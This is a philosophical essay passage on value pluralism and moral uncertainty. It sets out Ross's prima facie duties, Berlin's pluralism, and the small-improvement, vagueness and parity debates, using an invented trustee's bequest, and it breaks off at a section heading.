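# Moral uncertainty and value pluralism: whether believing in many values should make an agent more tentative

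## Many values, moral uncertainty and disagreement: what the question asks

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values or duties, which do not reduce to one another or to a single higher value. Monism is the view that only one thing fundamentally matters, and that whatever else seems to matter does so because it contributes to that one thing. Moral uncertainty, by contrast, is a state of mind in which someone is unsure about basic moral claims rather than about facts.

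People often think that believing in many values should make an agent more tentative. Someone who sees that liberty, loyalty and welfare all count, and that they conflict, may conclude that nobody should act on moral convictions with much confidence, least of all against people who disagree. The natural starting points for that thought are Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, and W. D. Ross, who held that there are several separate duties. Some philosophers reply that a person can hold many values and still choose firmly. Others say that moral doubt calls for weighing the possibilities and then acting, or that it should make no difference to action at all. Who is right depends a good deal on what "many values", "doubt" and "tentative" mean.

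### One basic value or several

Almost everyone accepts that there are many good things. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only basic good, can value friendship, health and novels as sources of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) therefore distinguishes foundational pluralism, the view that there are several values at the most basic level, from non-foundational pluralism, the view that the many values people choose between all contribute to one more fundamental value. Monists, who believe in only one basic value, can accept the second view but not the first.

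A test from Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* makes the difference easier to see. A person lists everything that is good in itself, then explains why each entry is good. A hedonist's list will be long, since it includes whole lives and outcomes, but the explanation will always be that the thing is an episode of pleasure or contains some. A pluralist's explanations will end sometimes in pleasure and sometimes in beauty or justice. Some pluralists go further and hold that goodness itself comes in several irreducible kinds, so that a pleasure and a piece of wisdom are good in different ways. Tucker counts Berlin among them.

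The line between pluralism and monism is not always clear. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher, thought that pleasure, beauty and certain relationships were all good in themselves, and Tucker counts him as a pluralist for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as a foundational monist because he also thought that all good things share one property, goodness, in varying amounts. For Moore, comparing two goods means asking which has more of that property. Pluralists who deny that goods share such a property need another way to explain how different values compare, and doubts about firm choice arise mostly from their view.

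How a person deliberates is poor evidence of whether they are a monist or a pluralist. A monist who cares only about welfare may find that people who treat promises as binding do more good than people who weigh the consequences each time, and so may do the same. Promise-keeping then works like a separate value in the monist's thinking, though it matters only because it promotes welfare.

Pluralists often appeal to regret. In an example from *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (2023), a mayor judges that it is best, all things considered, to build a highway through a forest because it will relieve congestion and improve her constituents' lives, but she still regrets losing the forest. If she had chosen more of one thing over less of it, she would seem to have nothing to regret. In *Conflicts of values* (1981), Bernard Williams makes the general point, which he credits to Berlin, that nobody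 can conceive of removing all conflict between values without losing something of value. However, Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reports the reply that even a single value can have irreducibly distinct aspects, such as the sharp pleasure of welcome news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on a beach, so a monist could also regret the pleasure forgone. Either way, the mayor's regret is no sign of doubt, since she can be entirely sure that building the highway is best.

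Pluralism also differs from relativism, the view that moral claims hold only relative to a person or a culture. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, rejects the idea that preferring kindness to concentration camps is a matter of taste, like taking milk in coffee. He thought that human values are many but finite, and that they are objective because pursuing them is part of being human. People can therefore understand why others pursue values they do not share. They need not accept those values, however, and Berlin thought that people had to fight Nazi values, by war if necessary.

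### No common unit, and no ranking

Chang distinguishes half a dozen uses of the word "incommensurable". Berlin applied it to values that people cannot fully realise together, such as justice and mercy. Chang recommends a narrower sense, which goes back to Aristotle, in which two values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measure. For example, there would be no scale on which fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure, or three times as valuable. A person can still rank such values by importance without a unit, or judge one option better than another by a rough margin.

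Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, at least if better, worse and equally good are the only ways they can compare. Chang thinks they are not, and has proposed a fourth, parity. Incomparability is always relative to a particular respect. For example, two careers might be incomparable in terms of well-being while one plainly offers more financial security.

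Incomparability is the more serious threat to choice. If a career in law and a career in medicine are incomparable in everything that matters to the chooser, then, on a widely held view, no reason can justify taking one over the other, and the chooser can only pick arbitrarily. Lacking a common unit does not by itself have this consequence. Tucker, however, assumes that incommensurable values are also incomparable, so that even an omniscient agent could not compare them. On Chang's usage, an argument from incommensurable values to arbitrary choice therefore needs the further premise that the values are incomparable, which Tucker's usage already includes.

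### Doubt about morals and doubt about facts

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces its subject with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could eat out at a pleasant restaurant, or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

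In this literature, a credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.4 that she must donate. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports choosing an option. Some theories allow choiceworthiness to be measured numerically, while others only rank the options. A theory that treats some values as incomparable leaves some pairs of options unranked.

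The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains the standard method for dealing with doubt about facts, using a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. The first will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, the first drug has an average score of 90 and each of the others has an average of 0. So Jill ought to prescribe the first drug, even though she is certain that one of the others would do better.

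Philosophers disagree about whether moral doubt works in the same way. Some recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which extends Jill's averaging to rival moral theories. Others deny that doubts about basic moral principles affect what a person ought to do.

### The trustee's bequest

An invented case can illustrate most of these distinctions. A trustee holds a bequest and has promised it to a village library, but the same money would buy medicine for strangers. The trustee can legally keep the promise (option A), buy the medicine (option B), or split the money between the two (option C). The trustee knows exactly what each option would bring about, so any remaining doubt is moral.

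| Option | Score if only welfare counts | Score if fidelity to promises governs |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the promise | 0 | 100 |
| B: buy medicine | 100 | 0 |
| C: split the money | 60 | 60 |

The numbers are stipulated rather than measured. In each column, 0 marks the worst of the three options and 100 the best. The 0 for option A does not mean that a library does nobody any good, just as 0 on the Celsius scale does not mean that there is no heat. The welfare column means that C lies 60 per cent of the way from A to B, so multiplying every number in that column by ten would describe the same moral view.

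The two columns are therefore separate scales, and the table gives no common unit for them. The table would still be valid if fidelity and welfare were incommensurable. The claim that a gain of 100 in one column matters as much as a gain of 100 in the other goes beyond the table. When the columns represent rival moral theories, philosophers call such a claim an intertheoretic comparison, and some think such comparisons are impossible.

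The split can score 60 on each side with only half the money because a score need not rise in proportion to the money spent. On the welfare side, the first half of the bequest can go to the patients who need medicine most, and the second half to milder cases. On the fidelity side, half the bequest might keep the library open and stocked, which is the more important part of the promise, while the other half would have added a reading room. If scores rose with the square root of the money, the split would score about 71 on each side; 60 assumes a curve closer to a straight line. At 50, the split would be a plain average of A and B.

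The fidelity score is the more debatable of the two. Someone with a strict view of promises would count a half-kept promise as broken and score C near 0. The stipulated 60 reflects the view that the breach is a matter of degree. C still resembles Jill's mild drug in one respect, since it is not the best option in either column.

### Four trustees

Pluralism is a view about what matters, while uncertainty concerns how sure someone is. Neither determines the other, and the bequest could fall to any of four people.

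The sure pluralist holds that fidelity and welfare are both basic, and has no doubt about how they weigh against each other in this case. If this trustee is certain that the promise weighs more, they will choose A without hesitation, but may still regret that patients go without medicine, as the mayor regrets the forest.

The unsure pluralist is equally certain that both values are real but does not know how much each should count. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formally describes such an agent, building on work by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Each value is a separate function that scores every act. The standard way to decide is to give each value a weight, add up the weighted scores and take the act with the highest total. This trustee has the scores in both columns of the table but does not know the weights.

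The sure monist is certain that only one value is basic. If that value is welfare, the promise matters only through its effects, and only the table's first column counts. A sure monist can still be very unsure about facts. In a more realistic version of the case, the trustee might be sure of the moral theory but have no idea whether the medicine will arrive.

The unsure monist is convinced that there is only one basic value but does not know which. This trustee might have a credence of 0.5 that only welfare counts and 0.5 that only fidelity counts.

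The unsure monist and a pluralist who gives the two values equal weight both attach 0.5 to each column, but they mean different things by it. The pluralist thinks both columns record something that matters, so choosing B certainly sacrifices something. The unsure monist thinks only one column matters but doesn't know which, so a trustee who chooses B may have sacrificed nothing.

The fourfold division leaves out some people, including anyone who is unsure whether pluralism itself is true. A person might be certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty has any value of its own. The example of the four trustees establishes the limited but important point that an argument going directly from "there are many values" to "be less sure" skips a step.

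Disagreement between people is distinct from both moral uncertainty and conflict between values. The mayor's conflict between road and forest would exist even if she were the only person in town. Two monists can disagree completely, one certain that only welfare counts and the other that only fidelity does, though neither feels any conflict between values. Two pluralists can accept the same values but disagree about how to weigh them. MacAskill and colleagues also separate these topics. They ask how a person should act given some degree of moral doubt, and largely leave aside how much doubt other people's disagreement should produce.

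### Five meanings of "tentative"

"Tentativeness" can mean five separate things, and advice to be tentative is hard to assess without knowing which one the adviser means.

Being more tentative can mean being less confident. Suppose a man who was sure he owed his brother an apology comes to think it only somewhat more likely than not. His belief has changed, but he may still apologise exactly as he had planned.

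Being tentative can mean hedging, which is choosing partly to limit the moral loss if one's preferred view is wrong. For example, a diner who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable might order the vegetable curry in case she is wrong, without becoming any less confident in her view.

Being tentative can also mean delaying a decision or inquiring further. A nurse asked by a patient's family to keep his diagnosis from him may say she needs a day to think and consult a colleague. Such inquiry can aim to improve the options rather than settle which value weighs more. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes an agent who examines the available acts more closely, hoping to find a version that does better on every value. Someone torn between a job abroad and caring for an ailing parent may discover that the employer has an office in the parent's town, and so not have to rank career against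 family.

A tentative person may also act at once but prefer acts that can be undone. For example, a couple unsure whether it is right to move a widowed father into a care home might book a room for three months and keep his flat.

Finally, there is restraint towards people who disagree. A vegetarian who is certain that eating meat is wrong does not lecture her guests about it, and lets her teenage son order a burger. She avoids pressuring other people even though she has no doubts about her view.

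An argument for one of these need not support the others, as the trustee's case shows. Option C is a natural way to hedge, but it involves no delay and cannot be reversed once the trustee has spent the money. Banking the whole bequest for a year leaves the money available for any option, but no later decision can help patients who die in that year. A trustee whose credence in the welfare view fell from 0.9 to 0.6 could still choose B. And a trustee who is quite certain that B is right might think it wrong to impose it on the villagers, to whom the promise was made and who disagree.

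## The case for humility: Ross and Berlin

Ross and Berlin both thought that basic values or duties conflict, and that no formula settles the conflicts. Ross concluded that people can never be certain which particular act is right. Berlin, thinking mainly about politics, concluded that nobody may sacrifice others to a vision of a perfect society, and that compromise is the best anyone can do.

### Ross on principles and verdicts

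In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argues against two simpler theories. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises never give way to duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought neither theory matches what people believe on reflection. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident, so promises sometimes give way. But if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, Ross thought the single extra unit could not justify breaking the promise, and that only a much larger difference would.

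He explains both cases with the idea of a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if no other morally significant feature were present. Besides keeping promises, Ross lists making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring people. He apologises for the name because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he means an objective fact about the situation. A trustee who rightly spends the bequest on medicine still has a real duty to the village, but the duty to the patients is weightier.

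Ross thought that the principles of prima facie duty are self-evident, like mathematical axioms, but that people still have to learn them. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls on a wire do too, and eventually sees that this must be true of any two things and two more. Similarly, people first see that they ought to keep particular promises, and later grasp that any promise creates some claim. Ross offered no proof of these principles and could only ask readers who disagreed to reflect again.

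Judging an act is difficult because it usually falls under several principles at once. Buying the medicine relieves distress but also breaks a promise. Ross went further and suggested that every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it, since hardly anything helps one person without harming another. Keeping a promise therefore does not settle whether an act is right, because its rightness also depends on its other features. Geometry is different in this respect, since an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its other properties.

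For Ross, a statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises. The verdict that the trustee should keep the promise is not self-evident, because there are considerations on both sides. No one can deduce it either, because the principles establish only that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act and leaving people in distress counts against it, and no further principle fixes how much each counts in this case. The verdict is therefore "probable opinion", and the trustee takes "a moral risk" whether they keep the promise or break it.

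Ross did think some duties are generally weightier than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he gave the duty not to harm people more weight than the duty to help them, and usually put promises, reparation and gratitude ahead of promoting the general good. The trustee therefore starts with a presumption in favour of the library, but that doesn't settle how much good the medicine would have to do to overturn it.

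Ross compares such verdicts with judging a poem. A reader might find the imagery beautiful and the rhymes clumsy, but cannot deduce from those two findings how good the poem is. The reader has to judge the whole poem with both in mind. On this view, a verdict can be based on reasons without following logically from them.

Ross also saw much truth in describing the right act as a "fortunate act". By "right" he meant the act that an omniscient agent would see to be their duty, which may not be the one that seems best on the available evidence. If a trustee reflects carefully and keeps the promise when helping the patients was in fact the weightier duty, they have done the wrong thing, though nobody should blame them. Acting rightly therefore takes some luck, but Ross denied that it is merely a matter of chance. Nobody knows which career or investment will turn out best, but people who think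 about such choices still tend to do better than people who act on a whim.

Ross's humility is therefore narrow. He is certain that we have a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and unsure only which matters more on a given occasion. Someone who accepts his theory has no reason to doubt either duty, and good reason to think that a monist who gives promises no weight of their own is mistaken. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a passage in which Ross allows that some of people's strongest moral aversions may be relics of forgotten taboos. If a taboo can feel like moral insight, certainty about the principles is less secure than the comparison with arithmetic implies.

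### What plurality adds

A monist can be just as unsure what to do, because the effects of an act are hard to predict. One of Ross's own reasons for saying that verdicts are never certain is that almost any act will eventually bring good or harm to many people in ways nobody foresees, which would be true even if we had only one duty.

Ross's other reason does depend on plurality. He says that even if we knew how much an act would benefit some people and disadvantage others, we would have no principle for concluding whether it was right or wrong on the whole. The bequest isolates this reason, because the trustee knows exactly what each option would bring about. A monist who counts only welfare can read the answer off the first column of the table. A trustee who follows Ross has both columns and must still judge whether the promise outweighs the medicine. Plurality can therefore leave a doubt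 that complete knowledge of the facts would not remove.

This extra doubt comes from the lack of a ranking, not simply from the number of values. The sure pluralist holds several values without this doubt, while some monists face a similar one. A hedonist might know every detail of two possible lives and still be unsure whether years of mild contentment contain more pleasure than a few months of joy. Ross assumed that goodness comes in definite amounts but denied that people can measure those amounts accurately.

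The doubt also need not be large. Suppose, as a simplification, that the trustee may add fidelity and welfare together, and that each point of fidelity in the table counts *w* times as much as each point of welfare. Option A is then worth 100*w*, option B is worth 100, and option C is worth 60 + 60*w*. A is best when *w* is above 1.5, B when it is below two-thirds, and C in between. A trustee who has no idea whether *w* is 2 or 5 can still be sure that A is best. Uncertainty about the weights makes the verdict uncertain only when the plausible weights fall on both sides of a threshold.

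Ross would not have accepted a fixed exchange rate between duties, but his own examples suggest that some conflicts between them are easy to settle. He has no hesitation about breaking a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident. His claim that verdicts are *never* certain depends partly on unforeseen consequences and partly on a strict standard for certainty, which only self-evidence or proof can meet. Yet a reader can be sure without proof that a great sonnet is better than the verse in a birthday card. Once the facts are settled, the plurality of duties by itself supports serious doubt when the duties are closely balanced, but very little when one clearly outweighs the others.

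### Less confidence or different action

Ross thought that a person facing conflicting duties should study the situation until they form a considered opinion that one duty is weightier, and then act on that duty. On this account, a trustee who is only 60 per cent confident that the promise outweighs the medicine should still keep the promise.

Ross finds moral risk on both sides of a choice, and delay is no safe default. A trustee who keeps the money in the bank while thinking it over risks failing both the patients and the village. Of the five kinds of tentativeness, Ross's argument supports lower confidence in verdicts and, to some extent, further inquiry, since he thought that reflection makes people more likely to do their duty. He gives no argument for preferring acts that can be undone.

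An argument from moral risk to hedging needs a separate principle about how to act when one does not know what is right. If every choice carries a moral risk, it seems sensible to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Ross does not take this step, and his idea of the right act does not fit it well. An omniscient agent in the place of Jill, the physician with three drugs, would prescribe the complete cure, so by Ross's standard prescribing the mild drug is certainly not the right act. If Jill aimed only to maximize her chance of doing the right act, she would have to gamble with the patient's life. Ross considers defining the right act as whatever it is reasonable to think one's duty, but rejects this as an unsatisfactory compromise between what is right and what is morally good.

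A trustee can also choose the split without hedging. If a point of fidelity counts as much as a point of welfare, option C is worth 120 and the others 100 each. A trustee certain of that weighting would choose C with complete confidence, because it honours most of both duties.

### Berlin on colliding values

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Berlin blames the slaughter of individuals in the name of historical ideals above all on the belief in a "final solution" in which all the values people have held turn out to be compatible. The prospect of permanent harmony for everyone can make almost any temporary cruelty seem worthwhile, and Berlin argues that anyone who thought such a state was within reach would regard any method of bringing it nearer as fully justified, however much freedom was lost.

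Berlin replied that people have no guarantee that values will harmonise, and that ordinary experience suggests they do not. Equality restricts individual liberty, loyalty to friends can conflict with loyalty to one's country, and justice can conflict with generosity. In a later lecture, which The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he described how he came to this view. As a student he had assumed that every genuine question has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt this. The ruthless civic virtues that built Rome could not be combined with Christian humility and unworldliness, and Machiavelli recognised no higher standard for deciding between them.

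The final form of Berlin's argument is stronger than an appeal to experience. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he calls the notion of a perfect whole "conceptually incoherent" and says that people are "doomed to choose" and may lose something irreplaceable whenever they do. For example, a judge who mercifully gives an offender less than the deserved sentence departs from strict justice, and greater wealth or better institutions would not change that.

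If no final solution exists, nobody can justify present cruelty by promising one. We are left with trade-offs, which Berlin describes in a 1994 message, reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), as so much liberty for so much equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* reports that he also recommended putting the avoidance of extreme suffering first and maintaining a "precarious equilibrium" between competing claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Berlin* sums up his advice as thinking clearly about the alternatives and choosing among them with humility. Berlin knew this would disappoint idealistic young people, and called it a very flat answer.

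Ross and Berlin disagree about whether moral conflicts always have a right answer, so the term "humility" needs some care. Ross thought that an omniscient agent would see which act was right. Berlin thought that clear and certain answers were impossible in principle, even for wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as holding that many conflicts have no single right answer. If two compromises are equally defensible and neither is uniquely right, a government that picks one has not missed the right answer. It can still misjudge how much suffering its policy will cause, but so can a monist government.

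Berlin's pluralism more directly supports another kind of humility, which is refusing to claim that one's own choice is the only reasonable one. In notes he wrote for a friend in 1981, Berlin calls it "a terrible and dangerous arrogance" to believe that one alone is right and that others cannot be right if they disagree.

### How much Berlin rules out

Berlin's argument works best against a fanatic who promises that all good things will eventually arrive together. But a revolutionary might admit that equality will always mean a loss of liberty, and insist that the loss is justified. Showing that perfect harmony is incoherent doesn't refute this person, who never claimed that harmony was possible. Even when values conflict, one compromise between them can still be the best, and someone could pursue that compromise ruthlessly.

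To answer such people, Berlin needs to add that no value always takes priority over the others, and that avoiding extreme suffering comes first. He believed both, but the second does not follow from pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to his humanism, a separate commitment to the primary importance of human beings.

Monists can also reject fanaticism. *The One and the Many*, a First Things review of one of Berlin's essay collections, largely grants his political case but denies that it shows the hope for harmony to be foolish. A religious believer might hope for a perfect society without trying to establish it by political means. A hedonist could also borrow one of Berlin's own arguments. *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes his observation that the dead are real, while the ideal for which they died remains unrealised.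 This argument is about the odds of success, so it applies whether there is one basic value or many.

Berlin called monism the root of every extremism. Even if he was right that all extremists are monists, a monist need not be an extremist. The reviewer in First Things doubts that he was right, since Berlin's own essays describe how people who prized self-assertion above any shared ideal could also become tyrants.

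In less extreme cases, Berlin left room for firm action. He pointed out that societies force children to be educated and forbid public executions because they judge ignorance and cruel pleasures to be worse than the restraint. He accepted that coercion for short-term goals may be justified when people are desperate enough, but he thought there should be absolute barriers against torture and against declaring people guilty without trial. He ended the 1958 lecture by praising those who stand by their convictions without claiming eternal validity for them. Whether his pluralism also supports a liberal state is a separate dispute.

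There is a somewhat better case for reading Berlin as an advocate of small steps. *Explorer*, a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, likens his approach to crossing a river by feeling for the stones. Berlin thought that solving one generation's problems creates new and unpredictable problems for the next, which is a good reason to prefer reversible policies. But this argument rests on how hard societies are to predict, so a monist can accept it too.

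None of the trustee's three options sacrifices anyone to a distant utopia, so Berlin's main argument rules out none of them. His talk of trade-offs doesn't specifically favour splitting the money, because giving up the library to pay for the medicine is a trade-off too. If the patients were in agony, Berlin's priority on avoiding extreme suffering would quite firmly favour option B. But a trustee who agreed with Berlin could not say that breaking the promise had sacrificed nothing of value, or that the villagers must have been confused to want their library.

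## The case for firm choice among plural values

Ross thought that there is a right answer for a trustee torn between the library and the medicine, though the trustee may miss it, while Berlin thought that many such conflicts have no single right answer. Some pluralists go further and argue that if neither option is better, the trustee cannot choose the worse one by mistake, and so can choose without hesitating.

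### What reasons leave open

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, contrasted what he called the rationalist and classical pictures of human action. In the rationalist picture, people normally do what they think the strongest reasons support. In the classical picture, which he accepted, reasons rule out the bad options and leave several "eligible" ones, and people choose among those. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* illustrates the classical picture with five takeaway restaurants in Reading. None of the five is better than another and they are not exactly equal, but all are better than every other restaurant in town. A diner has reason to avoid the other restaurants, and can simply order from any of the five.

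Raz thought this situation was common. According to Elson, Raz argued that only a person's desires could plausibly rank all the options that other reasons leave unranked, and that desires are not reasons. For example, someone who wants to swim on a hot day wants to because the water will be refreshing. The refreshment is the reason to swim, and the desire to swim is not a further reason. If Raz is right, a person will often have good reasons for each of several options but no decisive reason for any of them.

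According to *Beyond Rationalism*, it follows from this view that a person's reasons do not fully explain what she does. In Raz's example, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. If she chooses music, she can say what is good about a life in music, but she may have no reason that shows why she chose it over law, even though she knew everything relevant when she decided.

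Thomas Nagel instead defends firm choice by appealing to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for good judgement in particular cases. His essay *The Fragmentation of Value* (1979) is about the mismatch between the many sources of value and the single decision a person must make when values conflict. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that someone who has taken justification as far as it will go may act without further justification, "but without irrationality either". A good head teacher, for example, might consistently judge well whether to expel disruptive pupils without being able to state the rule she follows.

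The encyclopedia objects that such judgement can look like magical vision unless pluralists explain how it works. The judgement also gives a different sort of firmness from Raz's. If a wise person would see that the trustee ought to keep the promise, a less wise trustee might not. Like Ross's view, Nagel's lets the trustee act without a proof, but the trustee may still be wrong.

Raz's view gives more support for firm choice. People who fear choosing wrongly usually fear passing over a better option. If no option is better, they cannot make that mistake, and further reflection cannot reveal a better one. Ruth Chang accepts this point but disagrees with Raz about why no option is better. The argument depends on such choices existing, and its supporters have a well-known argument that they do.

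### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the woman choosing between law and music has thought hard about both careers, and neither seems better for her. The law firm then raises its offer by £1,000 a year. This improves the legal career slightly, but it still does not seem better than the musical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the legal one better, so they were not equal. And if neither was better, then none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) held between them.

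The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces ideas about preferences related to this argument to the 1950s. Chang's version, in *Hard Choices* (2017), adds that all the comparisons must concern the same thing, such as how good each career would be for the person choosing. Otherwise a critic could reply that the raise made no difference because money was never relevant. She also cites experimental work suggesting that people do make the judgements the argument relies on.

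The bequest can illustrate the argument if the trustee cannot split the money between the library and the medicine. With *w* again as the weight of a point of fidelity, the promise (100*w*) and the medicine (100) are equal only if *w* is 1. Suppose the supplier adds enough free medicine to raise option B's score to 105. A trustee who thought that *w* was exactly 1 would then have to choose B, so a trustee who still finds neither option better does not think that *w* is exactly 1.

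But this trustee might not know what *w* is. If it could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, keeping the promise is worth somewhere between 80 and 120. The trustee could not tell whether A is better than B, and adding 5 points to B would not settle the question. One option could still be better than the other. The argument needs the premise that neither option *is* better, and a person who cannot tell which is better may not be justified in asserting that premise.

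### Four explanations

#### Ignorance

Donald Regan, a philosopher who defends Moore's view of goodness, holds that if two things are described fully enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal. On his view, people who cannot rank two careers are missing something about them. The trustee who cannot rank A and B would then be like someone guessing which of two distant hills is higher. One hill is probably higher, so the guess may be wrong.

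The first of Chang's two replies is that a person's own judgement is authoritative on some questions. In *Hard Choices*, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what fact about how the desserts taste to her she could be missing.

Chang's other reply is that people can be practically certain of things they cannot prove. Someone on the way to work may be sure enough she turned off the kitchen light that she doesn't go back to check. She would need to be much surer that she hadn't left a baby in a hot car. Chang thinks people can sometimes be sure enough, in this sense, that neither of two careers is better.

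These replies are more convincing for desserts than for the bequest. Nobody has special authority over how much a promise to a village weighs against other people's medicine. The stakes are also high, so by Chang's account the trustee needs a lot of confidence before treating the matter as settled. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, says her reasons for rejecting ignorance as the explanation are "by no means conclusive". Ignorance is therefore hardest to rule out in the serious moral cases where people most want to know whether to hesitate.

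If ignorance is the explanation, the trustee has reason to be less confident, and perhaps to inquire further. But if a month of inquiry has brought the trustee no closer to an answer, a second month will probably not help, and patients may die in the meantime.

#### Vagueness

It may be neither true nor false that a man of 178 cm is tall, and measuring him again would not settle the question. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks hard comparisons are like this. He compares one musical career with a range of legal careers, from terrible to superb. The worst legal careers are clearly worse than the musical career, and the best are clearly better. For some in the middle, it is neither true nor false that they are better.

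Broome also argues that this middle zone cannot contain careers where it is plainly false that either is better. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Suppose there were a zone where neither was better, with a gradual boundary between it and the zone where law was better. Near that boundary, it would be false that music was better, but neither true nor false that law was. By the collapsing principle, law would then be better, so the boundary could not be gradual.

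Other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to the principle. Elson and others defend the vagueness view on simpler grounds. Everyone already accepts that words such as "tall" and "bald" are vague, so if vagueness also explains hard comparisons, philosophers don't need to add anything more mysterious.

On this view, every value of *w* from 0.8 to 1.2 might be an acceptable way to make the comparison precise, with no hidden fact about which is correct. Elson argues that the trustee may then choose either option, since no critic could truly say that the other was definitely the one to choose. Some philosophers are stricter and think it would be indeterminate whether the choice was permissible. That might be uncomfortable for the trustee, but inquiry would not uncover a right answer.

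Chang rejects the vagueness view because she thinks it makes hard choices too easy. She argues that if it is indeterminate what someone should do, it is always reasonable to settle the matter arbitrarily, yet people choosing careers do not feel they could just toss a coin. Elson replies that vagueness also makes people linger. Someone asked to pick out the shortest tall man in a crowded room will probably look at several men for a while, even though no amount of looking will reveal a sharp line between the tall men and the rest.

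#### Incomparability

Raz holds that the two careers are incomparable. If the same is true of the library and the medicine, no value of *w* is correct, even roughly. The trustee could still judge that spending the bequest on a yacht would be worse than either. But no discovery about fidelity or welfare could show that the promise mattered more than the medicine.

Raz thinks this leaves the trustee free to choose either option, but Chang thinks it rules out a rational choice between them. She says that people "pick" between equally good options, such as two identical tins of soup, and that this is reasonable because both tins are good enough to take. When options are incomparable, she says that people "plump" for one without any guidance from reasons. Even if Chang is right that the trustee cannot choose rationally, the trustee does not risk overlooking the better option on either account.

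#### Parity

Chang's own explanation is that the options are on a par. She distinguishes whether a difference in value has any size from whether it favours one item. If one item is better, the difference has a size and favours that item. If two items are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious, but in very different ways, so the difference between them is greater than that between two helpings of the same sorbet.

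Parity is odd because it is not transitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. The small-improvement argument has the same pattern. If parity is coherent, two options can be comparable even though a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other.

If the library and the medicine are on a par, there is again no better option for the trustee to miss. Of the four explanations, only ignorance would make hesitation a fear of getting a fact wrong. But the trustee may not know which explanation is correct. A trustee who sees a 70 per cent chance that the options are on a par and a 30 per cent chance that one is better still has some reason to fear a mistake. So the argument for choosing without hesitation fully works only for someone confident that neither option is better.

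### Commitment

Chang also has a theory of how people can choose between options that are on a par. She thinks that most reasons are "given", meaning that they come from facts about the world. The pay is a given reason to become a lawyer, and the intellectual excitement is a given reason to become a philosopher. When given reasons are on a par, she argues, a person can create a further reason by committing to something. Someone who commits to a life of intellectual excitement may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while a friend in the same position who commits to financial security may have most reason to become a lawyer.

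People don't have to commit. They can "drift" into law because it is the safest course or will please their parents, and Chang does not think this is irrational. A commitment also can't create a reason to do something that the given reasons already rule out, such as murder.

Elson doubts that people have this power. A woman who promises to give a friend £10 creates a new reason by changing the facts, since there is now a promise, whereas Chang's commitments are supposed to change how much existing facts count by an act of will alone. Elson also questions one of Chang's arguments for these commitments. Chang observes that people reasonably keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better, but stop once they see that two options are exactly equal. She suggests that they continue in the first case because they are creating reasons. But Elson kept searching after finding what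 seemed to be the best travel insurance, partly to make sure and partly for reassurance, and eventually bought the same policy. He suggests that people may keep thinking about careers for similar reasons.

Elson's explanation seems enough to account for the behaviour, though it doesn't show that commitments never create reasons. It also means that someone who keeps deliberating may just be getting used to a big decision, rather than fearing that they got the answer wrong.

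Choosing freely can leave an agent worse off over time. Suppose the clarinettist is later offered a legal job slightly worse than the one she turned down. That job may also be on a par with music, so she may take it. In two permissible steps, she has given up a good legal career for a worse one, and further switches could make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that constant switching misunderstands what makes a career worth having, since few people succeed at a career without staying in it. A commitment to music would also give her a reason to stay. But according to *Hard Choices*, she can undo a commitment a moment after making it, so this protects her only while she remains committed. To choose firmly, then, she needs to make her decision without agonising and also stick to it.

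### Regret without doubt

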